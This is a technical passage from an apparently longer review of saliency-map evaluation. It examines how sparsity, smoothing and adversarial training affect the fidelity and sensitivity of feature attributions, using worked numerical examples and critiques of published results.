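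Entropy and the Gini index can rank two maps in opposite orders of sparsity. The map $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,0)$ has an entropy of 0.693 and a Gini index of 0.50, while $(0.79,\,0.07,\,0.07,\,0.07)$ has an entropy of 0.745 and a Gini index of 0.54. The map with two equal features is sparser by entropy, but the map with one dominant feature is sparser by the Gini index.

Adding three irrelevant features, each with a score of zero, to $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ doesn't change the entropy, but it doubles the Gini index from 0.333 to 0.667. Handwritten digits consist mostly of black pixels, so an ordinary model's maps can have a high Gini index even without any effort to make them sparse. For this reason, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* reports the increase in the index over an ordinary model instead of the index itself.

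### Rescaling the scores

Suppose a model's output is the sum of its three features' contributions, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that the map $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ is exactly right. Squaring the scores and dividing by their new sum makes the map sparser, as does keeping only the top score. The infidelity column is for a test that removes each of the seven non-empty subsets of features equally often.

| Map | Entropy | Gini index | Shares above 0.01 | Shares above 0.05 | Insertion | Deletion | Infidelity |
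| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.898 | 0.333 | 3 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Squared: (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) | 0.594 | 0.507 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.014 |
| Top score only: (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 or 0.600 | 0.333 or 0.400 | 0.074 |

Squaring lowers the entropy by a third but can't change the insertion and deletion scores, because the features stay in the same order. Any difference between sparse and dense maps on these two tests must therefore come from how the methods rank the features, or from ties among features with a score of zero.

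Infidelity does change, because squaring a correct map gives values that no longer match how much each feature contributes. Whether sparsity reduces fidelity can therefore depend on the fidelity measure, even for the same pair of maps.

Squaring a signed map can change the order of its features, because it ranks them by absolute size, and for the loan applicant it reverses the order. Squaring the absolute values and then restoring the signs keeps the original order.

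Rescaling can raise or lower sensitivity. If a small input change turns $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ into $(0.3,\,0.6,\,0.1)$, the map moves by a Euclidean distance of 0.424, but the map with scores squared and rescaled to sum to 1 moves by 0.830. If the input change turns $(0.9,\,0.1)$ into $(0.8,\,0.2)$, the distance is 0.141 before squaring and 0.066 after. Squaring magnifies a change in which feature ranks first, and shrinks changes that leave the top feature well ahead. So a sparser map isn't necessarily less stable, though it will often look that way when the top features have similar scores.

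### Cutting small scores to zero

Keeping only the top attribution score, by contrast, ties the second and third features, so both scores get worse if the software puts them in the wrong order.

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, measured this loss of fidelity on photographs. They scored fidelity as the average fall in the model's output over the first 20, 50 or 100 steps of removing pixels in order of importance. They tested a plain gradient map with its small scores removed and sparse variants of two smoothing methods, Sparsified SmoothGrad and MoreauGrad. MoreauGrad finds its map by solving an optimisation problem, with a penalty that favours sparse maps. The table shows how much fidelity each sparse map lost compared with its dense counterpart.

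| Sparse map | Dense counterpart | Loss at 20 steps | Loss at 50 steps | Loss at 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient with small scores cut | gradient | 2.75% | 18.93% | 36.16% |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | 25.34% | 24.84% | 18.13% |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | SmoothGrad | 11.29% | 32.32% | 45.61% |

Ties seem to explain the first row. Cutting the small scores doesn't reorder the large ones, so the first steps remove nearly the same pixels as before, and the loss grows as the test reaches pixels that the map no longer ranks. Sparsified SmoothGrad loses a quarter of its fidelity within 20 steps, which suggests that it also changes the order of the top pixels. Post-processing therefore increased sparsity and reduced fidelity in all three cases, but probably not for the same reason. Ranking the methods by these percentages would be unreliable, since the maps may not be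 equally sparse.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* to improve stability. The method comes with an easily computed guarantee of robustness against attacks on the input. This is a counterexample to the idea that sparse maps must be more sensitive. However, the method also averages over noisy copies of the input, and a guarantee against attack isn't the same as low max-sensitivity.

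Sparse maps can also look more stable than they are. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different random starting points and slightly different data, then compared their maps using SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images. Sparsified SmoothGrad scored well mainly because both maps were nearly empty, but the overlap of the top features showed that the maps highlighted different regions. The Euclidean distances discussed earlier are biased against sparse maps, so whether a sparse method counts as stable can depend on the similarity measure.

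Cutting every map to the same number of features is also a problem if the model uses more features for some inputs. Dai and colleagues compared explanations for different groups of people, such as men and women in a credit dataset, and found significant differences in sparsity in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method. They warn that forcing equal sparsity may reduce fidelity considerably where the model relies on more information for one group.

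### Training the model to have sparse gradients

Instead of editing the map, one can train a model whose gradients are sparse to begin with. Adversarial training does this as a side effect. It replaces each training example with the altered copy that raises the model's loss (its training error) the most, on the condition that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For small changes $\delta$, the loss $\mathcal L$ changes by about $\delta\cdot\nabla\mathcal L$. The worst $\delta$ moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which gives

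$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i|\partial_i\mathcal L(x)|$$

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. The gradients $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$ have the same Euclidean norm, 5, but their absolute sums are 7 and 5, so the penalty is smaller for the sparse one. If the limit applies instead to the Euclidean norm of the whole change, the penalty is the gradient's Euclidean norm, which is the same for both gradients.

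Gong and colleagues derive this approximation. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study a close variant of standard adversarial training for networks with one hidden layer. They prove that, as the dataset and the network grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers available, one that minimises a combination of the average absolute gradient sum and the network's complexity.

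Their experiments used standard training on much deeper networks. Larger values of $\varepsilon$ gave sparser gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by both the share of derivatives below a fixed threshold and the Hoyer measure. The threshold result alone would be weak evidence, because adversarial training also shrinks gradients overall, so more derivatives fall below any fixed threshold. The Hoyer result avoids this problem because the measure does not depend on scale. Neither a Euclidean limit on the changes nor stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) increased Hoyer sparsity, which fits the theory well.

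The effect extends to attributions other than plain gradients. On CIFAR-10, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training raised the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. Penalising the absolute size of the network's weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. For a logistic regression model that detects spam, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.17 for adversarial training and 0.15 for the weight penalty. Such a model has one weight per feature, so a zero weight means a zero attribution. In a deep network, setting individual weights to zero doesn't remove a pixel's influence, because the pixel can still affect the output through many other weights.

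Gong and colleagues claim that sparsity obtained this way does not reduce fidelity, since the explanation is still the plain gradient. That is true by definition if fidelity means agreement with the plain gradient, so their DiffROAR results are more informative. DiffROAR retrains networks on images without their highest-scored pixels and on images without their lowest-scored pixels, and takes the difference in accuracy. A larger difference is better.

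| Training on a ten-class subset of ImageNet | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 46.5% | 1.81 | 89.0% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 56.7% | 2.95 | 90.5% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 62.0% | 2.12 | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 65.5% | 1.97 | 78.9% |

A small $\varepsilon$ improved all three numbers. Increasing it made the maps sparser, but removed most of the gain in DiffROAR and lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The text calls this drop "minor", which understates it. DiffROAR relies on retraining, so the earlier objections to ROAR apply, but the pattern suggests that only strong sparsity involved a trade-off here. Adding the gradient penalty directly to ordinary training did not produce structured maps, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation.

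Another test used artificial images in which some regions identify the class and others only show where the object is. When both kinds of region counted as relevant, adversarial training lowered the share of them that the maps recovered, from 9.9% to 6.4%. When only the identifying regions counted, it raised the share from 44.5% to 65.1%. The sparser maps had dropped the regions that only show location. We can't tell from these figures whether the adversarially trained model had stopped using those regions or its maps had stopped showing them, and only the second would be a loss of fidelity.

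In single-layer models, sparsity and stability increase together. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* proves that adversarial training of such models is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty for unstable explanations. The penalty is the total magnitude of the Integrated Gradients scores between an input and its worst-case neighbour, a proxy for the change in the map. For deep networks, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that adversarial training typically made maps sparser and more stable relative to changes in the input, but could make them less stable relative to changes in the output. This may be partly because a robust model's output changes less, so dividing the change in the map by the change in the output can give a larger ratio even if the map changes no more than before. Adding a block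 that smooths the network's internal feature maps improved stability and kept most of the sparsity.

### Averaging can undo sparsity

Averaging sparse maps can produce a less sparse one. In a two-feature example from Bhatt and colleagues, the maps $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have an entropy of 0, but their average, $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, has an entropy of $\ln 2\approx0.693$, the highest possible for two features. Smoothing has the same effect if the map for each noisy copy highlights a different pixel.

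The opposite can happen when scores have different signs. The maps $(1,\,0.5)$ and $(-1,\,0.5)$ both have an entropy of 0.637, but their average is $(0,\,0.5)$, with an entropy of 0. The first feature's score was noise that cancelled out. So smoothing makes a map denser if the copies disagree about where the important features are, and sparser if they disagree mainly about the signs of unimportant ones. Squaring the gradients before averaging, as SmoothGrad-squared does, rules out cancellation. (Whether smoothing also costs fidelity is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

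Bhatt and colleagues propose two ways to combine maps without raising the entropy above that of any original. The first moves each original map towards the average, one feature at a time, as long as the entropy keeps falling. It also moves the average towards each original, then keeps the best result. The second searches the straight line between each pair of maps for the point with the lowest entropy, then repeats the search with the points it found.

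Satisfying the guarantee can discard information, as their own example shows. A map with an entropy of 0 has only one non-zero score, so any combination of $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ that satisfies the guarantee must drop one of the two features. For maps without negative scores, the lowest entropy on the line is always at one of its ends, so the line search selects an original map instead of combining two. That may be sensible, but the result no longer contains information from all the maps.

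### Do dense maps rank features worse?

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) blame density for the weak insertion results of their method, Grad-ELLM. The method scores each token (a word or word piece) in a language model's prompt. It multiplies a weight based on the model's attention, which measures how strongly one token draws on another, by a factor based on gradients. Attention normally concentrates on a few tokens, so Huang and Chan spread the weights more evenly to get a denser map. They argue that the scores in a dense map are so close together that a little noise can change their order.

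They also ran the method with the original, more concentrated attention, which makes it possible to check this explanation. Their tests record how often the model's answer flips, so the usual directions are reversed: higher is better for deletion and lower for insertion. The averages over three classification datasets are:

| Language model | Attention weights | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
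| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | spread out | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| Llama | original | 0.284 | 0.158 |
| Mistral | spread out | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| Mistral | original | 0.270 | 0.176 |

The sparser version does better on both tests for Llama but very slightly worse on both for Mistral. Density may have hurt the Llama results, but it can't be a general explanation.

Rescaling changes the order of the tokens here because it happens inside the method, before the attention weights are multiplied by the gradient factors. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and gradient factors of 1 and 3. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.9, so the second token ranks higher. Squaring the weights first gives scores of 0.36 and 0.27, so the first token ranks higher. Squaring the finished scores would not have changed the order. To isolate the effect of sparsity, a study should therefore rescale the finished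 map.

Huang and Chan also examine soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which use each token's score as the probability of keeping it in the prompt or dropping it, respectively. The density of the scores therefore directly affects the results. With the scores $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$, the soft sufficiency test keeps one token on average, but with their squares it keeps only 0.46. On film reviews, a map of random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while the sparse gradient methods kept about 20. The random map scored 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better, and the gradient methods scored 0.086 to 0.089.

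Huang and Chan remove this advantage by raising all the scores in a map to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. With this correction, the random map came last on sufficiency for both language models. The correction worked less well on comprehensiveness, where the random map's average of 0.779 for Llama still beat three real methods, including raw attention at 0.768. Huang and Chan conclude that their measures reward selectivity and not mere density, which the sufficiency results support better than the comprehensiveness results.

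### Adding magnitudes to the insertion and deletion curves

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), the variant proposed in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, keeps the insertion and deletion tests but makes them respond to the sizes of the scores. At each step of insertion it compares two curves. One is the model's output, adjusted so that it never falls and runs from 0 to 1. The other is the share of the map's total magnitude that belongs to the features inserted so far:

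$$D_k=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

MAS subtracts the gap between the curves from the insertion curve as a penalty and adds it to the deletion curve, then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. In the additive example, the output during insertion runs 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1. The original map's shares are the same, so it has no penalty and keeps its scores of 0.667 for insertion and 0.333 for deletion. The squared map's shares run 0, 0.783, 0.978, 1, so its insertion score falls to 0.580 and its deletion score rises to 0.420, both of which are worse. The ordinary tests miss this distortion because they give both maps the same scores.

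MAS also detects a constant added to every score. In the paper's experiments, adding between 5% and 50% of the maximum score to every pixel's score changed the MAS results by 20% to 28% but did not change the order-based results.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. For a picture of a warplane, a variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.992 on ordinary insertion, and guided backpropagation, which suppresses negative signals when computing gradients, scored 0.975. Penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 reduced these scores to 0.809 and 0.908. The paper regards this as a correction because the guided backpropagation map looks sharper and less noisy. But a cleaner appearance isn't evidence of fidelity. Gong and colleagues cite sanity checks in which both guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were insufficiently sensitive to the model or the data behind it.

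An ordinary insertion score of 0.99 means that the model classified the image as a warplane almost as soon as the first pixels appeared. To match such a steep curve, an attribution map has to put nearly all its magnitude on those few pixels, so in such cases MAS insertion partly measures sparsity.

MAS insertion can even give a higher score to a map that leaves out real evidence. In the earlier redundancy example, the cat's face alone brings the output to 1, and the tail alone brings it to 0.9. The sparse map $(1,0,0)$ and the denser map $(0.5,\,0.45,\,0.05)$ tie on ordinary insertion at 0.833. On MAS insertion, the sparse map still scores 0.833 but the denser one falls to 0.650, although only the denser map gives the tail any credit. MAS deletion, where lower is better, favors the denser map, which scores 0.517 against 0.833 for the sparse map (again with the carpet ranked ahead of the tail).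 The paper recommends reporting insertion minus deletion, which gives 0.133 for the denser map and 0 for the sparse one.

MAS ranked methods more consistently from image to image than the ordinary tests did. For ResNet101 on ImageNet, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. It rose much less for insertion minus deletion, from 0.657 to 0.715. Some of MAS's consistency may come from measuring noisiness, which is fairly constant for a given method, and the three methods compared were chosen because their maps look very different.

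## Whether lowering sensitivity costs fidelity

Smoothing is the usual way to make an attribution less sensitive. Yeh and colleagues prove that moderate smoothing can lower infidelity along with sensitivity. But Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a SmoothGrad map can lose fidelity as it becomes more stable.

Both results can hold because raw maps fluctuate for different reasons. Sometimes the fluctuations are so fine that they hardly affect the output over the distances a fidelity test covers, and averaging removes noise. In other cases, the model uses different features for neighbouring inputs, so averaging blends explanations of different behaviour.

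### The map with the lowest infidelity

Infidelity is a mean squared error, so finding the map that minimises it is a least-squares regression of the output changes on the random perturbations $I$ that cause them. Yeh and colleagues write the solution as

$$\phi^*=\left(\mathbb{E}_I[II^\top]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_I\left[II^\top v_I\right]$$

where $v_I$ is the average gradient along the straight line from $x-I$ to $x$, as in Integrated Gradients. The result is a weighted average of gradients over all the perturbations in the test. SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but only over small noise around the input. So averaging is compatible with high fidelity, provided that it covers the changes the fidelity test makes.

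The choice of perturbation determines which familiar method is optimal. If the test sets one feature at a time to zero, multiplying the best map's scores by the feature values gives occlusion. If it removes random subsets of features, suitably weighted by size, the best map gives Shapley values. If it changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, the plain gradient is optimal, so smoothing it can't improve infidelity.

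The optimal map can still contain a wrong score. In the earlier redundancy example, the model outputs 1 for the cat's face alone and 0.9 for the tail without the face, and the carpet has no effect. If the test removes each of the seven non-empty subsets equally often, the regression gives 0.4375 to the face, 0.3375 to the tail and −0.1125 to the carpet. This map's infidelity is 0.072, lower than the 0.117 of the denser map considered earlier, which gave the carpet 0.05. The carpet's score should be 0, but a negative score lowers infidelity by offsetting errors elsewhere. Those errors arise because no sum of three scores can represent the redundancy between face and tail.

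### Bounds for smoothed maps

Let $k(x,z)$ be the weight that smoothing gives to the neighbour $z$ of the input $x$, with weights that add up to 1, and let $\phi_k$ be the smoothed map. Yeh and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_k,x,r)\le\int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi,z,r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The smoothed map's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the raw map over the neighbourhood. If the raw map has a max-sensitivity of 1 at a tenth of the neighbours and 0 at the rest, the smoothed map's max-sensitivity can't exceed 0.1. Because the bound depends on the neighbourhood average, smoothing can increase sensitivity at $x$ if the raw map has low sensitivity there but high sensitivity nearby.

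The bound on infidelity has a similar form:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k,x)\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

Both constants depend on how well the neighbours' maps predict the model's output changes at $x$. $C_2$ is the share of the mean squared prediction error that remains when the neighbours' errors are averaged before squaring. It is at most 1, and it is small if some maps predict too much and others too little. $C_1$ measures how much the model's true output changes differ between $x$ and its neighbours, relative to the maps' prediction errors. It is small when the maps vary much more than the model does. Both constants take the worst case over all inputs.

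With $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.5$, the fraction is 0.625, so the smoothed map's infidelity is at least 37.5% below the neighbourhood average. Raising $C_1$ to 0.09 increases the fraction to 1.25, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

The published theorem requires only that $C_1\le1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, which is too weak. The bound's denominator, $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$, is positive only if $C_1$ is below ¼. At $C_1=0.5$ it is −0.414, which would make the upper bound on an average of squares negative, which is impossible. The error is in the step of the proof that divides by this denominator without first showing that it is positive.

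An earlier step of the proof drops a squared term with a minus sign. Keeping that term repairs the proof by changing the denominator to $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, which is positive for any $C_1$ below 1 and also gives a tighter bound. The published condition is then more than sufficient.

Yeh and colleagues also argue in the other direction that excess sensitivity implies poor fidelity somewhere nearby. Let $A$ be the largest average shift, within radius $r$, in the map's predicted output change. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the largest average shifts in the model's output around the original input and around the perturbed one. Then infidelity reaches at least $\left(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\right)^2$ somewhere within the radius. This holds only if $A$ is larger than $B+B'$, a condition missing from the theorem. Without it, the formula would give a positive lower bound even for a linear model's gradient map, which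 never changes and has zero infidelity.

### What Yeh and colleagues measured

The experiments used 50 images per dataset and smoothed each map over 200 copies of the image, each with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel. For the plain maps of handwritten digits, the infidelity test moved the whole image to a black baseline with added noise. For the other maps, which multiply the scores by the pixel values, it removed square patches. The table shows selected results, and lower values are better throughout.

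| Images | Method | Max-sensitivity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity, raw → smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, plain maps | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Digits, plain maps | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| Digits, multiplied by pixels | Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
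| ImageNet | Gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Guided backpropagation | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both sensitivity and infidelity for every method on every dataset. This slightly overstates their full results, in which two of the 24 comparisons are ties and none got worse. Infidelity fell by 55% for plain gradients on digits but by less than 1% for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved the gradient map's sensitivity but left its infidelity almost unchanged, which is useful to anyone who wants a stable map but is a weaker result than improving both.

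The trade-off reappears among the best maps, where lower infidelity usually came with higher sensitivity. On ImageNet, the map that minimises infidelity for square patches scored 0.04, far below the others, but its max-sensitivity of 1.33 was the highest. For plain maps of digits, the infidelity-minimising map had an infidelity of 0.51 and a max-sensitivity of 0.35, while smoothed gradients had 1.84 and 0.23. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. The infidelity-minimising map came first on both measures only for digit maps multiplied by the pixels. Raw gradients did badly on both measures, which left room for smoothing to improve both.

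Too much smoothing also made low sensitivity conflict with fidelity again. When Yeh and colleagues increased the noise on digits from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Adding noise therefore improved both measures until infidelity reached its lowest point, after which it lowered sensitivity but made fidelity worse.

Two further experiments cast doubt on the value of the fidelity gain from smoothing. In one, images had a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and Yeh and colleagues trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attribution maps and judged which half the model used. Smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, the level of guessing, a difference of one correct answer out of the 32 given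 for each method. People reached 88% with the map that minimised infidelity, but the perturbation used to compute that map removed one half of the image at a time, so it was designed for this question.

The other experiment replaced the final layer of an ImageNet network with random weights and compared the maps before and after. A map that reflects the model should change a great deal, so a lower correlation is better. Smoothing reduced the rank correlation between the two gradient maps from 0.17 to 0.10. With absolute values, which many displays of gradient maps use, smoothing increased the correlation from 0.57 to 0.62.

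### Tan and Tian's argument

Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of the model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without a loss of fidelity. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel, which amounts to explaining a smoothed version of it, gives strictly more robust explanations. However, fidelity may fall. They argue that this trade-off can arise for any model, prove that it exists for SmoothGrad, and support the theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

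The case where lowering sensitivity doesn't reduce fidelity is easiest to see for gradients. If the curvature of the model's output never exceeds $L$, the gradient can change by at most $Lr$ within a radius $r$. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient's infidelity also has an upper limit, proportional to $L^2$. A model with low curvature therefore allows gradient maps that are both stable and faithful. For a linear model, the gradient's sensitivity and infidelity are both zero.

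Results for a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples fit this well. Its raw gradient maps had a max-sensitivity of 0.21 and an infidelity of 0.36, compared with 2.32 and 2.42 for an ordinary classifier. Smoothing the robust model's maps lowered these only to 0.13 and 0.35, so there was little fidelity left to gain. But part of the improvement in infidelity may come from scale, because infidelity is in squared units of the output and a robust model's output may change less.

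A model with a stable output can still have unstable gradient maps, because tiny ripples in a function can change its slope a lot while barely affecting its value. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) disputes the wider assumption that image classifiers with robust predictions also have robust explanations. It finds that making explanations more robust doesn't necessarily flatten the explanation loss around the input, although a flatter classification loss does go with more robust predictions. Training for one kind of robustness therefore doesn't guarantee the other.

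The costly case also follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a model's output is a probability that varies without jumps, and that smoothing adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each feature. Whatever the model, the SmoothGrad map then satisfies approximately

$$\|\phi_\sigma(x)\|\le\frac{0.40}{\sigma},\qquad \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_\sigma,x,r)\le\frac{0.48\,r}{\sigma^2}$$

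for Euclidean distances. Doubling the noise halves the limit on the map's size and quarters the limit on its sensitivity. This guarantees stability even for a very erratic model, but it does so by shrinking every map towards zero. A zero map predicts that no perturbation will change the output. If some amount of smoothing gives a lower infidelity than the zero map, then adding more noise must eventually raise the infidelity again, as it did in the digit experiment.

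Rescaling the smoothed map can restore its magnitude, but the map still describes the model's average behaviour over a wide region. Whether this is a loss of fidelity depends on whether the user wanted to explain the model itself or that average.

Some reported trade-offs follow from the definition of fidelity. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) measures fidelity by how close a smoothed map is to the raw gradient, and finds that fidelity falls as the noise increases. The raw gradient has a perfect score on this measure, so smoothing can only match it or do worse. The stability in that study also differs from sensitivity, because it concerns how much a map changes when random aspects of the training change.

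Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, give a better reason to value the raw gradient. They point out that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. If a network does depend on one pixel, the noisy-looking gradient map is the accurate one. A map that smooths away the sharp transitions may be easier to read, but it describes a substitute for the network. They call the resulting discrepancy an "explanation gap".

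### A function where smoothing helps

The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ is almost a straight line, with ripples 0.01 high. Its slope is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which equals 11 at $x=0$ and falls to −9 near $x=0.003$. Averaging the slope over normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives almost exactly 1, because the ripples cancel out.

| Step from 0 | Actual output change | Raw slope predicts | Smoothed slope predicts |
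| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.008 | 11 | 1 |

For a unit step, smoothing reduces infidelity from 99.8 to less than 0.0001 and max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.01 from 20 to practically zero. Both constants in the infidelity bound are around one in a million, because the slopes vary widely while the model's response to a unit step barely varies. The lower bound on infidelity is nearly exact, since it requires a value of at least 99 somewhere within that radius.

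For a step of 0.0001, however, the raw slope is right, but the smoothed one is off by a factor of about eleven. Even in this favourable example, smoothing helps only if the user cares about changes much larger than the ripples. Someone studying adversarial attacks, which use very small changes, might need the raw slope.

The amount of noise matters too. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the averaged slope is still 7.1, because the noise covers only part of a ripple. The noise must be wide compared with the fluctuations it is meant to remove but narrow compared with the changes the explanation should describe.

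Yeh and colleagues make the same point with their two-feature function, whose gradient switches between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At the input $(20,\,11.9)$ the gradient gives the second feature no importance, yet raising that feature by 4 increases the output from 16 to 18. Smoothing the gradient over a very large region gives about $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

### A function where smoothing hurts

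Now suppose a model returns $x_1$ when a context feature $g$ is within 0.1 of 0, and returns $x_2$ otherwise. The input has $x_1=x_2=1$ and $g=0$. Changing $g$ alone doesn't change the output, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so $g$ gets no score. The raw gradient for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $(1,0)$, which is exactly right because the model ignores $x_2$ here. Once $g$ is more than 0.1 away from 0, the gradient becomes $(0,1)$, which is also exactly right.

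Smoothing averages over noisy values of $g$, so it mixes these two correct maps. The table uses normally distributed noise and a zero baseline. The fidelity tests remove or insert only $x_1$ and $x_2$, and infidelity is averaged over removing $x_1$, $x_2$, or both.

| Map | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Max-sensitivity, radius 0.15 | Entropy | Deletion | Insertion | Infidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
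| Raw | 1, 0 | 1.414 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Smoothed, noise 0.05 | 0.954, 0.046 | 1.125 | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| Smoothed, noise 0.2 | 0.383, 0.617 | 0.123 | 0.665 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.254 |

Light smoothing lowers sensitivity with almost no loss of fidelity. With noise of 0.05, sensitivity falls by a fifth, the insertion and deletion scores don't change, and infidelity rises by only 0.001. With noise of 0.2, sensitivity falls by 91%, but the map now ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, although $x_2$ has no effect on this prediction. Insertion and deletion go from the best possible scores to the worst. The map also becomes much less sparse.

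Fidelity appears to decline suddenly or gradually, depending on the measure. The two features swap places in the ranking at a noise level of about 0.148. At 0.14, sensitivity has already fallen to 0.285 while insertion and deletion are still perfect, but infidelity, which also depends on the sizes of the attribution scores, has risen to 0.15. A study that used only insertion and deletion could therefore report a large gain in stability without any loss of fidelity.

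The infidelity theorem does not rule out a loss of fidelity in this example. Every raw map perfectly predicts the output changes for its own input, so all the variation between maps comes from the model rather than the attribution method, and $C_1$ equals 1. Any reduction in sensitivity therefore makes a correct map less accurate.

Smoothing can even increase sensitivity at a smaller radius. If $g$ moves by no more than 0.05, the raw map stays at $(1,0)$, so its max-sensitivity is 0. The map smoothed with noise of 0.05 has a max-sensitivity of 0.162, because the average starts to include inputs on the other side of the switch. Tan and Tian's result that smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust therefore can't hold for max-sensitivity at every input and radius.

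Where lowering sensitivity does reduce fidelity, one option is to choose the balance explicitly. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) computes explanations that weigh fidelity against robustness directly. A minimal version starts with the raw maps $(1,0)$ at $g=0$ and $(0,1)$ at $g=0.15$, and finds two new maps that minimise the sum of their squared distances from their respective raw maps plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance between them. With $\lambda=0.5$, the solutions are $(0.75,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,0.75)$, which are half as far apart as the raw maps and still rank the right feature first. This ranking holds for any finite $\lambda$, whereas heavy smoothing reversed it.

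### Medians and robust fidelity

*Is your explanation stable?* presents MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), which replaces the average with an estimate of the median. A single extreme map can distort an average. If five noisy copies give a feature scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.95, the mean is 0.28 but the median is 0.12.

MeTFA computes a map for each noisy copy of the input. For each feature, it then finds a confidence interval for the median score and averages the scores inside it. The interval requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, because each score is equally likely to land above or below the median. With 10 copies, for example, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score has about a 98% chance of containing the true median. MeTFA can also test whether a feature's median score is above a chosen threshold, and mark the feature as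 significantly important, significantly unimportant or neither.

MeTFA slightly worsened scores on ordinary fidelity measures such as insertion and deletion when applied to image attributions from several methods, including plain gradients, RISE and LIME. It greatly improved scores on robust versions of these measures, which cover the neighbourhood of the input instead of a single point. In text experiments with the explainer LEMNA, it improved ordinary fidelity, robust fidelity and stability.

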